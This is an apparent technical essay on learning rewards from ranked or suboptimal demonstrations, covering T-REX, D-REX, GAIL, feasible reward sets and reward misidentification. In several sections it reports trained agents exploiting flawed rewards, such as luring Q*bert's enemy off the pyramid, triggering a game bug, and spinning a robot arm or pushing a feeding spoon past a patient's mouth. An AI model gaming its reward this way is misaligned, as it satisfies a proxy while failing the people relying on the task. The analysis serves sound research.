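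Real comparisons also contain less information than random ones. Twelve ranked trajectories form 66 pairs, but only the 11 pairs that are adjacent in the ranking add information, because a learned reward that orders those correctly also orders the other 55 correctly. D-REX's Atari network computes its reward from 64 features in its last hidden layer. If those features were fixed in advance, the weights could still change in at least 53 independent directions without affecting any comparison. Snippets supply thousands more comparisons, though some of their labels are wrong.

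The 11 comparisons may also repeat one another. Suppose the clumsy runner's attempts last 20 seconds, and that each extra metre comes with one more second upright:

| Behaviour | Metres | Seconds upright | Return with weights −1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst run | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Middle run | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Best run | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Standing still | 0 | 20 | 40 |

All three comparisons imply the same constraint, that the two weights have a positive sum. A weight of −1 on distance and 2 on staying upright satisfies this and ranks the runs correctly, but it gives the highest reward to standing still. More runs along the same line wouldn't rule it out. A run that covered 8 metres and then fell would rule it out if the judge preferred that run to one that covered 6 metres and stayed upright for longer. Brown and colleagues accept that nobody can sample random comparisons in practice, and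 offer noise as an easy way to produce varied runs.

When rewards are linear and the ranking has no errors, Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, gives the exact condition for a guaranteed improvement. A policy beats the best demonstration under *every* reward that fits the ranking if and only if its features exceed the best demonstration's by a sum of positive multiples of the differences between ranked demonstrations. In the example, a run of 16 metres with 20 seconds upright is certain to be better than the best demonstrated run, because it adds 5 to each feature, just as the step from the middle run to the best one did. A run of 20 metres with 15 seconds upright is not guaranteed to be better, although it is far better if the true reward is distance.

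Syed and Schapire's guarantee follows the same logic but uses the known signs of the features instead of ranked pairs. Unlike the sufficient condition, this test doesn't involve the true reward, so a user who knows the relevant features can apply it. However, T-REX learns its features from pixels or joint angles and optimises one of the many rewards that fit the rankings.

### What no ranking can determine

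Skalse and colleagues find that even an error-free ranking of every possible trajectory may show only which outcomes are better, not by how much. That isn't enough to choose a policy when outcomes depend on chance.

Suppose a safe gait always covers 9 metres, while a risky one covers 10 metres half of the time and otherwise ends in an immediate fall. A judge ranks 10 metres first, 9 metres second and the fall last. Returns of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, but so do 10, 1 and 0. The safe gait has the higher expected return under the first set (9 against 5), while the risky gait has the higher one under the second (5 against 1). Comparisons between different sums of rewards can narrow down the sizes of the returns in some environments, but not in others.

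A judge could settle the matter by comparing the gambles themselves, for example a guaranteed 9 metres against an even chance of 10 metres or a fall. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons of this kind determine the reward except for its scale, potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the reward for transitions that can't occur in the training environment. Such shaping never changes which policy is best.

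That last ambiguity matters if the robot later works in a different environment. A robot that learns to run on dry ground never slips on ice, so comparisons of its runs can't determine how bad slipping is. Demonstrations by an optimal policy leave even more of the reward undetermined. If the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, then any action whose consequences differ in the new environment could have any expected reward there. Comparisons of trajectories avoid this particular problem, because the judge sees which state each action led to.

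### How many comparisons, and of what

With a limited number of comparisons, it matters which behaviours they cover. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive a guarantee for rewards that are linear in $d$ known features and judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model. In a slightly simplified form, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's shortfall from the optimal policy after $n$ comparisons is at most

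$$C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}} \;\cdot\; \big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\bar{\phi}(\pi^*) - v)\big\|_2.$$

Here $C$ depends on the size of the rewards, $\bar{\phi}(\pi^*)$ is the average feature vector of the optimal policy, and $v$ is a reference point, such as the most common feature vector in the data. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared options differ in each direction. The second factor, the *coverage* term, is large when the optimal policy differs from the reference in ways that the comparisons rarely test. A version for whole trajectories sums the features over each trajectory.

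With distance as the only feature, the coverage term is easy to calculate. Suppose the best possible run is 20 metres longer than the reference. If the runs in each comparison typically differ by 2 metres, the coverage term is 20/2 = 10. If they typically differ by 5 metres, it is 4. Other things being equal, the first dataset needs about six times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Under these assumptions, a learner can go well beyond its demonstrations, but it needs more data the further it has to go. The guarantee also requires the reward to be linear in the features, so it doesn't apply to the runner who should have stopped at 5 metres, whose reward isn't linear in distance.

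This bound applies only to a *pessimistic* learner, which scores each policy by the lowest return that is plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that the ordinary procedure, fitting the most likely reward and then maximising it, can fail. In their four-action example, the ordinary learner falls short by at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons $n > 1$, while the pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

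Suppose a judge compares gaits A and B thousands of times but compares gait C only once, with A. If C is worse than A by 1 point, the Bradley–Terry model gives the judge a 27 per cent chance of preferring C. If that happens, the most likely reward ranks C highest and the learner adopts it. More comparisons of A with B don't make this error less likely, so the average loss stays at about 0.27. A pessimistic learner would stay with A because a single comparison gives little evidence about C.

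T-REX and D-REX both follow the ordinary procedure. Zhu and colleagues note that their pessimistic algorithm can't be applied directly to a neural network, and that developers instead use approximations, such as a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting policy.

A pessimistic learner can still beat the demonstrator. The guarantee holds when any other policy replaces the optimal one in the formula, so the learner is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator if some policy does so by more than that policy's bound. But pessimism can also limit improvement, because behaviour much better than the demonstrator's is usually rare in the data or absent from it, and the learner discounts such behaviour unless the features connect it to something the judge has compared.

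### Several demonstrators of known shortfall

Some theorists study the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward that fits the data, instead of choosing a single reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) studies how much this set shrinks when the learner observes both an optimal expert and weaker ones whose shortfall is at most a known amount $\xi$. The paper's example is a racing team that has recordings of professionals, test drivers and trainees.

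Suppose the best expert chooses action 1, a weaker expert chooses action 2, and each action has a reward between 0 and 1. The best expert's choice implies that $r_1 \ge r_2$, which leaves half of all possible pairs of rewards. If the weaker expert's reward is at most 0.1 below the best expert's, then $r_1 - r_2 \le 0.1$, and only 9.5 per cent of all pairs remain. More generally, a bound on a weaker expert's shortfall limits how bad the actions that only that expert takes can be. A weaker expert adds no information if it always acts like the best one, or if its shortfall could be as large as any policy's.

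From a known shortfall, the learner can infer that one demonstration isn't *much* worse than another. This is nearly the opposite of the information in a ranking, which is that one demonstration is worse. To use known shortfalls, the learner also needs enough data on every weaker expert, and more if the expert rarely takes some actions.

Poiani and colleagues require an optimal expert, which a learner with only poor demonstrations lacks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* removes this requirement. For each demonstrator, it finds the set of rewards under which that demonstrator's shortfall is at most the declared amount, then keeps only the rewards common to all these sets. Adding a demonstrator can therefore shrink this final set but never enlarge it. The new demonstrator shrinks it exactly when some reward in the set would give that demonstrator a shortfall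 larger than the declared amount.

For instance, suppose the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. The earlier demonstrators used 100 pairs, and a new one spends 20 per cent of its time on other pairs. A reward of 0.01 for each of the 100 pairs and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, but the new one falls short of optimal by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. If the new demonstrator is known to fall short by less than that, this reward cannot be the true one.

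Two theorems in the paper bound how far the remaining rewards can be from the truth, measured by the largest shortfall that any of them assigns to the truly optimal policy. The first gives a small bound if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the optimal policy and has a small declared shortfall. The second requires only that each seriously wrong reward conflict with at least one demonstrator, even if no demonstrator is near-optimal.

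The second theorem can work with a team of specialists, such as 20 demonstrators who each know a different shortcut and miss the other 19. Under a wrong reward that makes the third shortcut a waste of time, the third demonstrator loses by taking it as well as by missing the other 19. Its shortfall then exceeds the declared amount, which rules out that reward. This works only if the declared shortfall is nearly exact. If it is too large, it covers the extra loss and no longer rules out the wrong reward.

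Neither theorem guarantees a good policy by itself. A constant reward, such as zero, makes every policy optimal, so it is always in the set. To avoid choosing it, the method selects the reward that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a baseline known to be much worse. Comparisons with a known margin between two demonstrators would also exclude the constant reward, so rankings are a useful addition to known shortfalls.

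The paper argues from a three-action counterexample that its approach succeeds where the T-REX loss fails. Of four demonstrators, one always takes the best action, two take the second action about 98 per cent of the time and the best one otherwise, and the last always takes the third. The data compare the last demonstrator with each of the other three. If the rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, the T-REX loss is lowest when the second action gets the whole reward, because that action appears in two of the winning demonstrations.

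However, these data leave out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the middling two. T-REX, which trains on pairs from a full ranking, would include them. With the original three comparisons, the loss is 1.33 if the second action gets the whole reward and 1.68 if the best action does. Adding the two missing comparisons raises these losses to 3.93 and 2.32, so the correct reward now has the lower loss. The counterexample shows that minimizing the loss can select the wrong reward when the ranking is incomplete, but not that it would do so with a complete ranking. The feasible-set method also had the advantage of being given the best demonstrator's shortfall, which was zero.

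Two tests used a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals. In one, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and in the other, each knew a single different portal. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best return under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps (lower is better).

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
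| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Specialists | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Specialists | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The specialists' result is more impressive, because the twentieth demonstrator in the other test was optimal. But a constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, so the figures don't show how well a policy trained on the learned reward would do. The researchers left out the ranking method and reported only that it did worse than the other two.

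A second test used a small language model and five demonstrators, each able to use only one of five arithmetic tools. The model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75 per cent when trained on all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing. The model had apparently combined skills from different demonstrators, although here too the researchers tested its scores and didn't train a policy on them.

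In practice, the main difficulty is estimating the shortfalls. A racing team could estimate them from lap times, but then it already has a good measure of the true return. For users without such a measure, the paper recommends starting with generous values and tightening them while monitoring performance on a validation test, but this also requires some way to measure the policy's true performance.

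## Do high scores show that the intended reward was learned?

A policy can get a high benchmark score by optimizing a reward that has little to do with what the demonstrator wanted. This probably happened in Q\*bert, where T-REX and D-REX both had their largest gains.

### Q\*bert and Pong

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change the colour of each one, while a snake called Coily gives chase and can be lured over the edge. T-REX scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. Brown and colleagues found that the policy scored by repeatedly luring Coily off the edge, which no demonstration showed. In the arcade original, Coily's fall is worth 500 points, while changing a cube's colour is worth at most 25.

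The learned reward probably didn't single out this trick. It extrapolated poorly in Q\*bert, and the score was masked, so the network had no access to the points. The policy also scored twice as high, at 66,082, when T-REX used rankings from paid workers, who got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. If worse rankings can lead to a much higher score, the score may depend mostly on whether PPO happens to find the trick.

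*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports similar behaviour in policies trained directly on the game's score, without a learned reward. The training algorithm tries random changes to a policy and combines the best ones. Instead of finishing the level, one policy jumped off the pyramid whenever an enemy was right next to it. The enemy followed, and its death earned enough points to replace the life lost in the jump. Another policy triggered a bug that made the platforms blink and earned nearly a million points, but it scored low in 22 of 30 trials.

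D-REX's score of 22,544 also came from a loophole. Brown and colleagues don't describe it, so it may or may not be one of these two. This isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because the true return is high. But the demonstrations contained no hint of the trick, so the scores are poor evidence that either method inferred much from the demonstrations.

In Pong, the T-REX policy lost by an average of 2 points, compared with 6 for the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues found that the reward had overfitted to the demonstrations and favoured long games without a clear win or loss. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the number of points played is a rough measure of its length:

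| Result for the player | Points played |
|---|---|
| Loses 0–21 | 21 |
| Loses 15–21, like T-REX's best demonstration | 36 |
| Loses 19–21, like the average T-REX game | 40 |
| Wins 21–7, like D-REX's best demonstration | 28 |
| Wins 21–0 | 21 |

Better players take longer to lose but less time to win. A preference for long games therefore helps a weak player until the games are about even. It would hurt a player who already wins, which may partly explain why D-REX lost by 9.5 points after learning from demonstrations that won on average.

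### A reward for staying alive

The preference for long games could come from the sigmoid that both methods apply to their Atari rewards, rather than from the demonstrations. The sigmoid makes every reward positive, since $1/(1+e^{-x})$ is above 0 for every $x$. An output of −2 becomes a reward of 0.12, and an untrained network that outputs 0 for every frame would give a reward of 0.5 per frame. The network can bring the reward for a bad frame close to 0 but not below it, so it can't make the agent prefer the end of the game to another bad frame.

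Brown and colleagues recognised that rewarding survival alone might be enough to do well, because players who survive longer usually score more. They tested this by training PPO in the same way with a constant reward of +1 at every step. The table also includes the best demonstrations given to T-REX.

| Game | Constant +1 | D-REX | D-REX's best demonstration | T-REX's best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
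| Beam Rider | 5,583.5 | 7,220.0 | 2,216 | 1,332 |
| Breakout | 68.9 | 94.7 | 59 | 32 |
| Enduro | 0 | 247.9 | 134 | 84 |
| Pong | −5.3 | −9.5 | 14 | −6 |
| Q\*bert | 17,073.8 | 22,543.8 | 850 | 800 |
| Seaquest | 1 | 801.0 | 720 | 600 |
| Space Invaders | 624 | 1,122.5 | 930 | 600 |

D-REX beat the constant reward in every game except Pong. The difference is clearest in Enduro and Seaquest, where agents trained on the constant reward scored almost no points. The researchers explain that a player can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing. An agent that earns the same reward for every step has no reason to overtake cars or shoot sharks, so D-REX's reward must depend on something besides survival.

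In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, though, the constant reward beat D-REX's best demonstration without using any demonstrations. Beating the best demonstration in these games therefore doesn't show that the intended reward was learned. The constant reward achieved 67 per cent of D-REX's gain over the best demonstration in Beam Rider, 75 per cent in Q\*bert and 28 per cent in Breakout. Only the rest of the gain can count as evidence for the learned reward.

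The comparison is worse for T-REX, which the researchers had published without such a control. An agent trained on the constant reward for staying alive outscores T-REX's best demonstration in five of these seven games, although only narrowly in Pong and Space Invaders. In Beam Rider it also outscores T-REX itself, which reached 3,336 after the same 50 million frames of training. T-REX does much better against this agent in Breakout, where it scored 221 to the agent's 69, and in Enduro, where it scored 587 to the agent's 0.

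### The same bias in GAIL

Researchers had already found this problem in GAIL. If $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator, a common form of GAIL's reward is

$$\hat{R}(s,a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big),$$

which can't be negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that it can make a policy prefer going round in circles to finishing the task.

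Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another policy goes to the second state, returns to the first, and only then follows the expert's route. If the discriminator is as accurate as possible on these two behaviours, the rewards are:

| Step | Share of the expert's steps | Share of the looping policy's steps | $D$ | Reward |
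|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state to second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Second state to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| Second state back to first | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. The discriminator identifies the step back as something the expert never does, but it cannot give a reward below zero. Stepping back therefore goes unpenalized and lets the policy collect the reward for the first step twice.

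On Hopper, a robot that has to keep its balance, the same bias helps. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for everything, so that every step earned the same reward. With no demonstrations and no reward learning, the policy reached a true return of about 1,000, a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved. (Hopper's true reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step the robot stays up, and an attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, so simply standing still is worth about 1,000.)

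Changing the sign doesn't solve the problem. A reward of $\log D(s,a)$ is never positive, which suits tasks the robot should finish quickly but encourages a hopper to fall over to stop losing points. Kostrikov and colleagues instead learn a reward for the state after an attempt has ended, which most methods implicitly set to zero. The discriminator can then reward or penalize an early ending, depending on what the expert did. On two simulated robot-arm tasks that should be finished as fast as possible, the positive reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method quickly learned to imitate them.

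A bonus for staying up may also help to explain why GAIL outperformed the demonstrator, which imitation supposedly can't do. On Hopper, in the D-REX comparison, GAIL had a return of 2,700, against 1,168 for the best demonstration and 2,072 for D-REX. In the T-REX experiments, it went farther than the best demonstration at all three stages of Hopper. GAIL evidently didn't match the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, since it would then have had the same return. But 2,700 is far more than standing still would earn, and the researchers didn't test GAIL with an untrained discriminator on these demonstrations.

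Imitation methods tend not to outperform the demonstrator, but they can. On Hopper, a method trained only to imitate gained more than D-REX did, so D-REX's gain there is weak evidence that it inferred the demonstrator's intention.

HalfCheetah is a better test because every attempt lasts the same number of steps, so a survival bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return. Such a bonus can't explain why D-REX's return there was five times the best demonstration's, or why T-REX went farther than the best demonstration at all three stages. The obvious explanation is a learned preference for moving forward.

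The documentation of imitation, a software library of imitation and reward learning algorithms, recommends testing only on tasks of fixed length, because a rule that ends an attempt on success or failure reveals a lot about the reward. By default, the library blocks training with GAIL, AIRL or the method of Christiano and colleagues on tasks of variable length. In CartPole, where the attempt ends when the pole falls, an algorithm only has to learn whether the reward is positive or negative. CartPole was also the only task on which the original T-REX beat the best demonstration in tests by Shah and colleagues.

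### Knowledge supplied by hand

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues gave D-REX four extra recordings, each 500 steps long, in which the player did nothing, and ranked them below all the others. Without these recordings, the learned reward was often slightly positive for just staying alive, and an agent trained with PPO would sometimes stay at the start screen and collect small rewards almost indefinitely instead of playing. The researchers acknowledge that the recordings add some domain knowledge. They argue that doing nothing is usually worse than attempting the task, but accept that it may be the best choice where the risks are extreme.

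The do-nothing recordings complicate the comparison with the constant reward. In Enduro and Seaquest, the constant reward failed because an agent could get as much reward by doing nothing, while D-REX had been trained on recordings that showed doing nothing is bad. A fairer control would have given +1 for every step except those that resembled these recordings. Part of D-REX's lead in these two games may therefore come from the extra recordings rather than from the noise ranking. T-REX also did well in both games, and the T-REX paper mentions no such recordings, so ranked play alone can probably teach more than survival there.

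The control penalty in T-REX's MuJoCo experiments is also outside knowledge. Brown and colleagues tested the penalty alone, but they don't report testing it with a constant reward, which would have been the natural comparison for Hopper.

Masking the score is different because it removes information from the network's input. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, show why it's necessary. They left the score on the screen and trained networks to predict the true reward of each step directly, which is much easier than inferring it from a ranking. In Seaquest, the network relied on the score display. Any change in those pixels meant that the player had just earned a point, so the network didn't need to read the digits. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead.

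Masking makes the Atari results more convincing, since the networks had to rely on other signs of good play. But masking requires someone who knows each game well enough to find everything on the screen that gives the answer away. For a new task, it may be unclear which parts of the image to hide.

### The best of three runs

The Atari scores of T-REX and D-REX, and D-REX's MuJoCo scores, come from the best of three training runs. A user without the true reward couldn't tell which run was best. T-REX's MuJoCo results don't have this problem because they are averages over five runs.

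If the scores of different runs follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 100 points, reporting the best run would therefore add about 85 points to the score. In Seaquest, D-REX beat the best demonstration by only 81 points, so the choice of run could account for the whole gain. Its 193-point lead in Space Invaders is also uncertain, because runs can differ by much more than this. In Cui and colleagues' tests of SSRR on HalfCheetah, for example, the best of three runs had more than twice the average return.

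The researchers chose the best run for the D-REX baselines as well, so the comparison between methods is fairer than the comparison with the demonstrations. The best demonstration is also harder to beat because it is the highest-scoring of ten games, while a policy's score is an average over 20. Neither fact makes up for the missing average over runs, which would have shown what a user could expect.

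### Looking inside the reward

Brown and colleagues had two main replies to the suspicion that their rewards were just bonuses for survival. One was a set of attention maps, which they made by covering a three-by-three-pixel patch of the screen, measuring how much the predicted reward changed, and repeating this across the whole image. The patches that change the reward most when covered are the ones the network relies on.

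Many of the maps look sensible. The Breakout network relied mainly on the remaining bricks, and the Beam Rider network on enemy ships and shots. In Seaquest, the D-REX network gave its lowest reward to the frame just before a shark hit the player's submarine. A constant reward would have been the same for that frame as for any other, so Brown and colleagues have good reason to say the network learned something useful about the game.

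Other maps are less reassuring. The D-REX network for Pong responded to the ball and paddles but also to artefacts outside the playing field. In Enduro, the frame with the highest predicted reward showed the lighting changing as the car entered a new section of the track. The change may be a sign of progress, but the network could also be rewarding getting far into the race rather than driving well. For Q\*bert, the maps highlighted various stairs, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

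The extrapolation plots were the other reply. For D-REX, they showed a fairly strong correlation between predicted and true returns on most tasks, including for players better than the demonstrator. This is good evidence that the intended reward was learned on HalfCheetah, where all attempts are equally long. It's weaker evidence in many Atari games, because better players last longer, so even a constant positive reward would predict higher returns for them. Plotting the average reward per frame, or comparing only games of similar length, would show whether the correlation is due to more than game length.

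Attention maps have a more general weakness, which Michaud and colleagues found in their own. The maps treat every change in the output as equally important, whether or not it matters to a policy. Multiplying all rewards by ten is a large change that leaves the best policy as it was, while the smaller change of swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may alter it completely. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore converted learned rewards into simpler, equivalent ones before visualising them, and found that the results were often much easier to understand. Researchers can also build the reward as a decision tree from the start, but according to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), this can make the method perform worse.

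Michaud and colleagues got clearer answers by designing inputs to test a specific guess. In a small grid world, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block, which was in one of two corners, and 0 otherwise. The attention maps suggested that the learned reward ignored where the goal had been before the agent moved. The researchers guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. This rule matches the true reward in the original world because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

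Deleting the goal from the image made the network output almost 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. With a goal in each corner, the network output about 0 when the agent reached one, because the other was still visible. With many goals on the screen, the reward became negative.

Yet a policy trained on this reward in the two-goal world did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal earned about 0 instead of 1, but every other position earned slightly less than 0, so a goal was still the best place to be. Similarly, in Seaquest, when the researchers hid the score that the network had learned to use, its output became much noisier, but a policy trained on that output still scored 540 points, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward.

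In both cases the score gave little indication of what the network had learned. Michaud and colleagues point out that the grid-world reward would fail badly in a world with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The agent would go straight to that object, because the learned reward is highest when the screen has no goals, and would earn a true return of zero.

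## What happens when an accurate learned reward is optimised?

In Michaud and colleagues' grid world, an odd reward still produced a good policy. Conversely, a learned reward can predict held-out preferences well, even almost perfectly, and still yield a poor true return when a policy optimises it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this failure *reward misidentification* and made the first systematic study of it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

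### Accurate rewards, failed policies

Tien and colleagues used three main tasks, all simulated. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it at six noise levels from 0 to 1. D-REX produces its runs the same way, but Tien and colleagues ranked theirs by true return instead of noise level, so the labels were correct.

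The largest dataset had 52,326 pairs from 324 runs, and the test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. After fitting the reward, the researchers froze it and trained a new policy on it for a million steps. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
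| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward to check whether the optimiser was to blame. The failed policy had a higher learned return than the successful one on Reacher (45.0 against 3.4), Feeding (277.2 against 124.0) and Itch Scratching (16.6 against 10.3). The fault was therefore in the reward, not the optimiser.

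The same check found no fault in the HalfCheetah reward learned from all 52,326 pairs. The policy trained on it had a true return of only 1,237, compared with 3,447 for a policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward also gave the better policy a higher score, 816 against 191, so the optimiser had failed to maximise it. Tien and colleagues think the learned reward was sound because HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. This is consistent with T-REX's success on the same robot. With only 780 pairs, however, the HalfCheetah reward was misidentified too, despite an accuracy of 97 per cent on held-out pairs.

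The rewards learned by T-REX and D-REX have to score behaviour that is better than any in their data. The rewards in this study did not need to, because the runs at noise level 0 came from the expert itself. The data already showed how to do the task and ranked those runs above the bad ones. The rewards failed because they scored unfamiliar *bad* behaviour incorrectly, so better demonstrations alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

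More data didn't reliably solve it either:

| Pairs | Reacher: test accuracy | Reacher: true return | Feeding: test accuracy | Feeding: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 89.1% | 5.7% |
| 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 96.0% | 43.7% |
| 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 97.6% | 60.3% |

Feeding improved steadily with more pairs. On Reacher, the most accurate reward led to by far the worst return, although success crept up from 4 to 10 per cent. (The policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.6.)

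### The spinning arm and the overshooting spoon

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. The true reward depends only on the tip's distance from the target and the torque the arm uses, so rotation speed shouldn't matter. But in the training runs, high speeds occurred slightly more often alongside high rewards, and the network had learned a small positive weight on speed.

A small weight on speed is harmless while speed stays in its usual range. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 1 point per step and each unit of speed is worth 0.01. If training runs differ in speed by at most 5 units, speed can change the score by only 0.05, and the reward orders nearly every pair correctly. But a policy that spins at 500 units earns 5 points per step without going near the target. These numbers are invented, but Tien and colleagues found that the actual learned reward also put a slight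 weight on a feature that the optimised policy could make very large.

The learned reward was lower for a folded arm than for an arm at the target when both appeared in test runs. It was wrong only when the folded arm was also spinning faster than in any recording.

In Feeding, the error concerned a feature that really does matter. The true reward falls with the spoon's distance from the mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. The network learned to minimise the *signed* distance, which is positive in front of the face and negative behind the mouth. Leaving out the parts of the reward that concern food and force, the two compare as follows:

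| Position of the spoon | Reward from the absolute distance | Reward from the signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | 10 |
| 30 cm behind | −30 | 30 |

Nearly all the recorded runs approach from the front, where the two rewards are identical. An expert run that ends at the mouth shows that 0 is better than 10 centimetres, but not that it is better than −10. The optimised policy moved the spoon into the face, past the mouth and behind the head. This is the same error as with the runner who should have stopped at 5 metres, except that these recordings included the right stopping point but too few runs that went beyond it.

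The Itch Scratching policy combined both errors. It minimised a signed distance, and it turned the last section of the arm in circles because the network had put too much weight on the commands to two joints. In the test runs, the learned reward correctly rated flailing below scratching, but the policy then found another way of flailing that the reward rated above scratching.

### Conditions that made it worse

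Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the labels and the network.

**Irrelevant inputs.** Reacher's reward network received joint angles and speeds, which the true reward doesn't use. Removing all such *distractor* features drastically improved the policy, and the policy did worse the more of them the network received. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because there the network misused a relevant feature, the signed distance.

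**Hidden causes.** In another Feeding experiment, the reward network couldn't observe what happened to the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth while spilling its contents, and succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the network could observe everything. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food itself. So the information that a policy needs to do a task may be less than the information a network needs to learn what the task is. (The fully informed reward did much better here than the 60 per cent in the main experiment, so results on Feeding evidently depend a lot on the details of the set-up.)

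A good scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact, and limited force. The network's inputs included all the measurements needed to infer this, but larger datasets, larger networks and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a policy that scratched. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether a scratch had happened. They suspect that networks tend to learn patterns in a few variables that hold throughout a run, rather than rules in which each variable matters only in certain circumstances.

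**Mistaken preferences.** The researchers simulated judges who chose at random when two runs were close, gave more weight to the end of a run, skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, or made the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time. The learned rewards remained accurate, but the policies trained on them got much worse. Some rewards with 99.5 per cent accuracy on validation pairs led to worse behaviour than others that were learned from less data and scored 98.5 per cent. The judge who chose at random between close runs got fewer than 3 per cent of the labels wrong, whereas T-REX had coped with 15 per cent of wrong pairs on Hopper, so tolerance for errors varies from task to task.

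Enlarging the reward network steadily improved performance only on Feeding, with the largest dataset. On Reacher with the same number of pairs, performance rose at first and then fell below the smallest network's. On the small datasets, larger networks did worse.

### Features that always occur together

Distractor features are most dangerous when the data can't separate them from the true cause. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation. A simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was always red in the training data. The learned reward ordered 98 per cent of held-out pairs correctly when the colours matched the training data, but only 54 per cent after the researchers swapped the colours.

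When the network received camera images instead of measurements, its accuracy fell from 83 to 17 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the reward favoured the red cube. On a similar task, pulling the larger cube, accuracy fell from 100 to 5 per cent. When Hwang and colleagues trained policies in the scenes with swapped colours, the policies' success broadly followed the accuracy of the rewards in those scenes.

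A held-out test can't detect this problem if it comes from the same source as the training data, because a reward for redness and a reward for size score equally well on it. Even a million more comparisons between large red cubes and small blue ones wouldn't help.

If the two features occasionally occur separately, more data can help, but slowly. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study this. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. An agent that knows the way walks to the goal and stops there, so still water is correlated with reaching the goal in the recordings. A reward for still water fits most of the comparisons, but it also rewards an agent for standing still anywhere.

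The researchers limited poor runs to at most a tenth of the data, because people who collect real recordings usually avoid failures. This leaves few examples of an agent standing still in the wrong place. In one test of ordinary preference learning, 6 of 25 training runs failed, while the rest did well. Success therefore depended partly on chance, and one successful run would be weak evidence about the next. The ordinary method normally had 300 comparisons on the simpler tasks. It still failed in some runs with 900, and needed 1,500 to become about as consistent as the researchers' own method.

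### Close to the true reward, but only on the training states

To see how a reward can pass its tests and still fail, Tien and colleagues measured its distance from the true reward on two sets of states: those in the training data and those visited during reinforcement learning. They used EPIC, a measure that ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards after removing the effects of shaping, then

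$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

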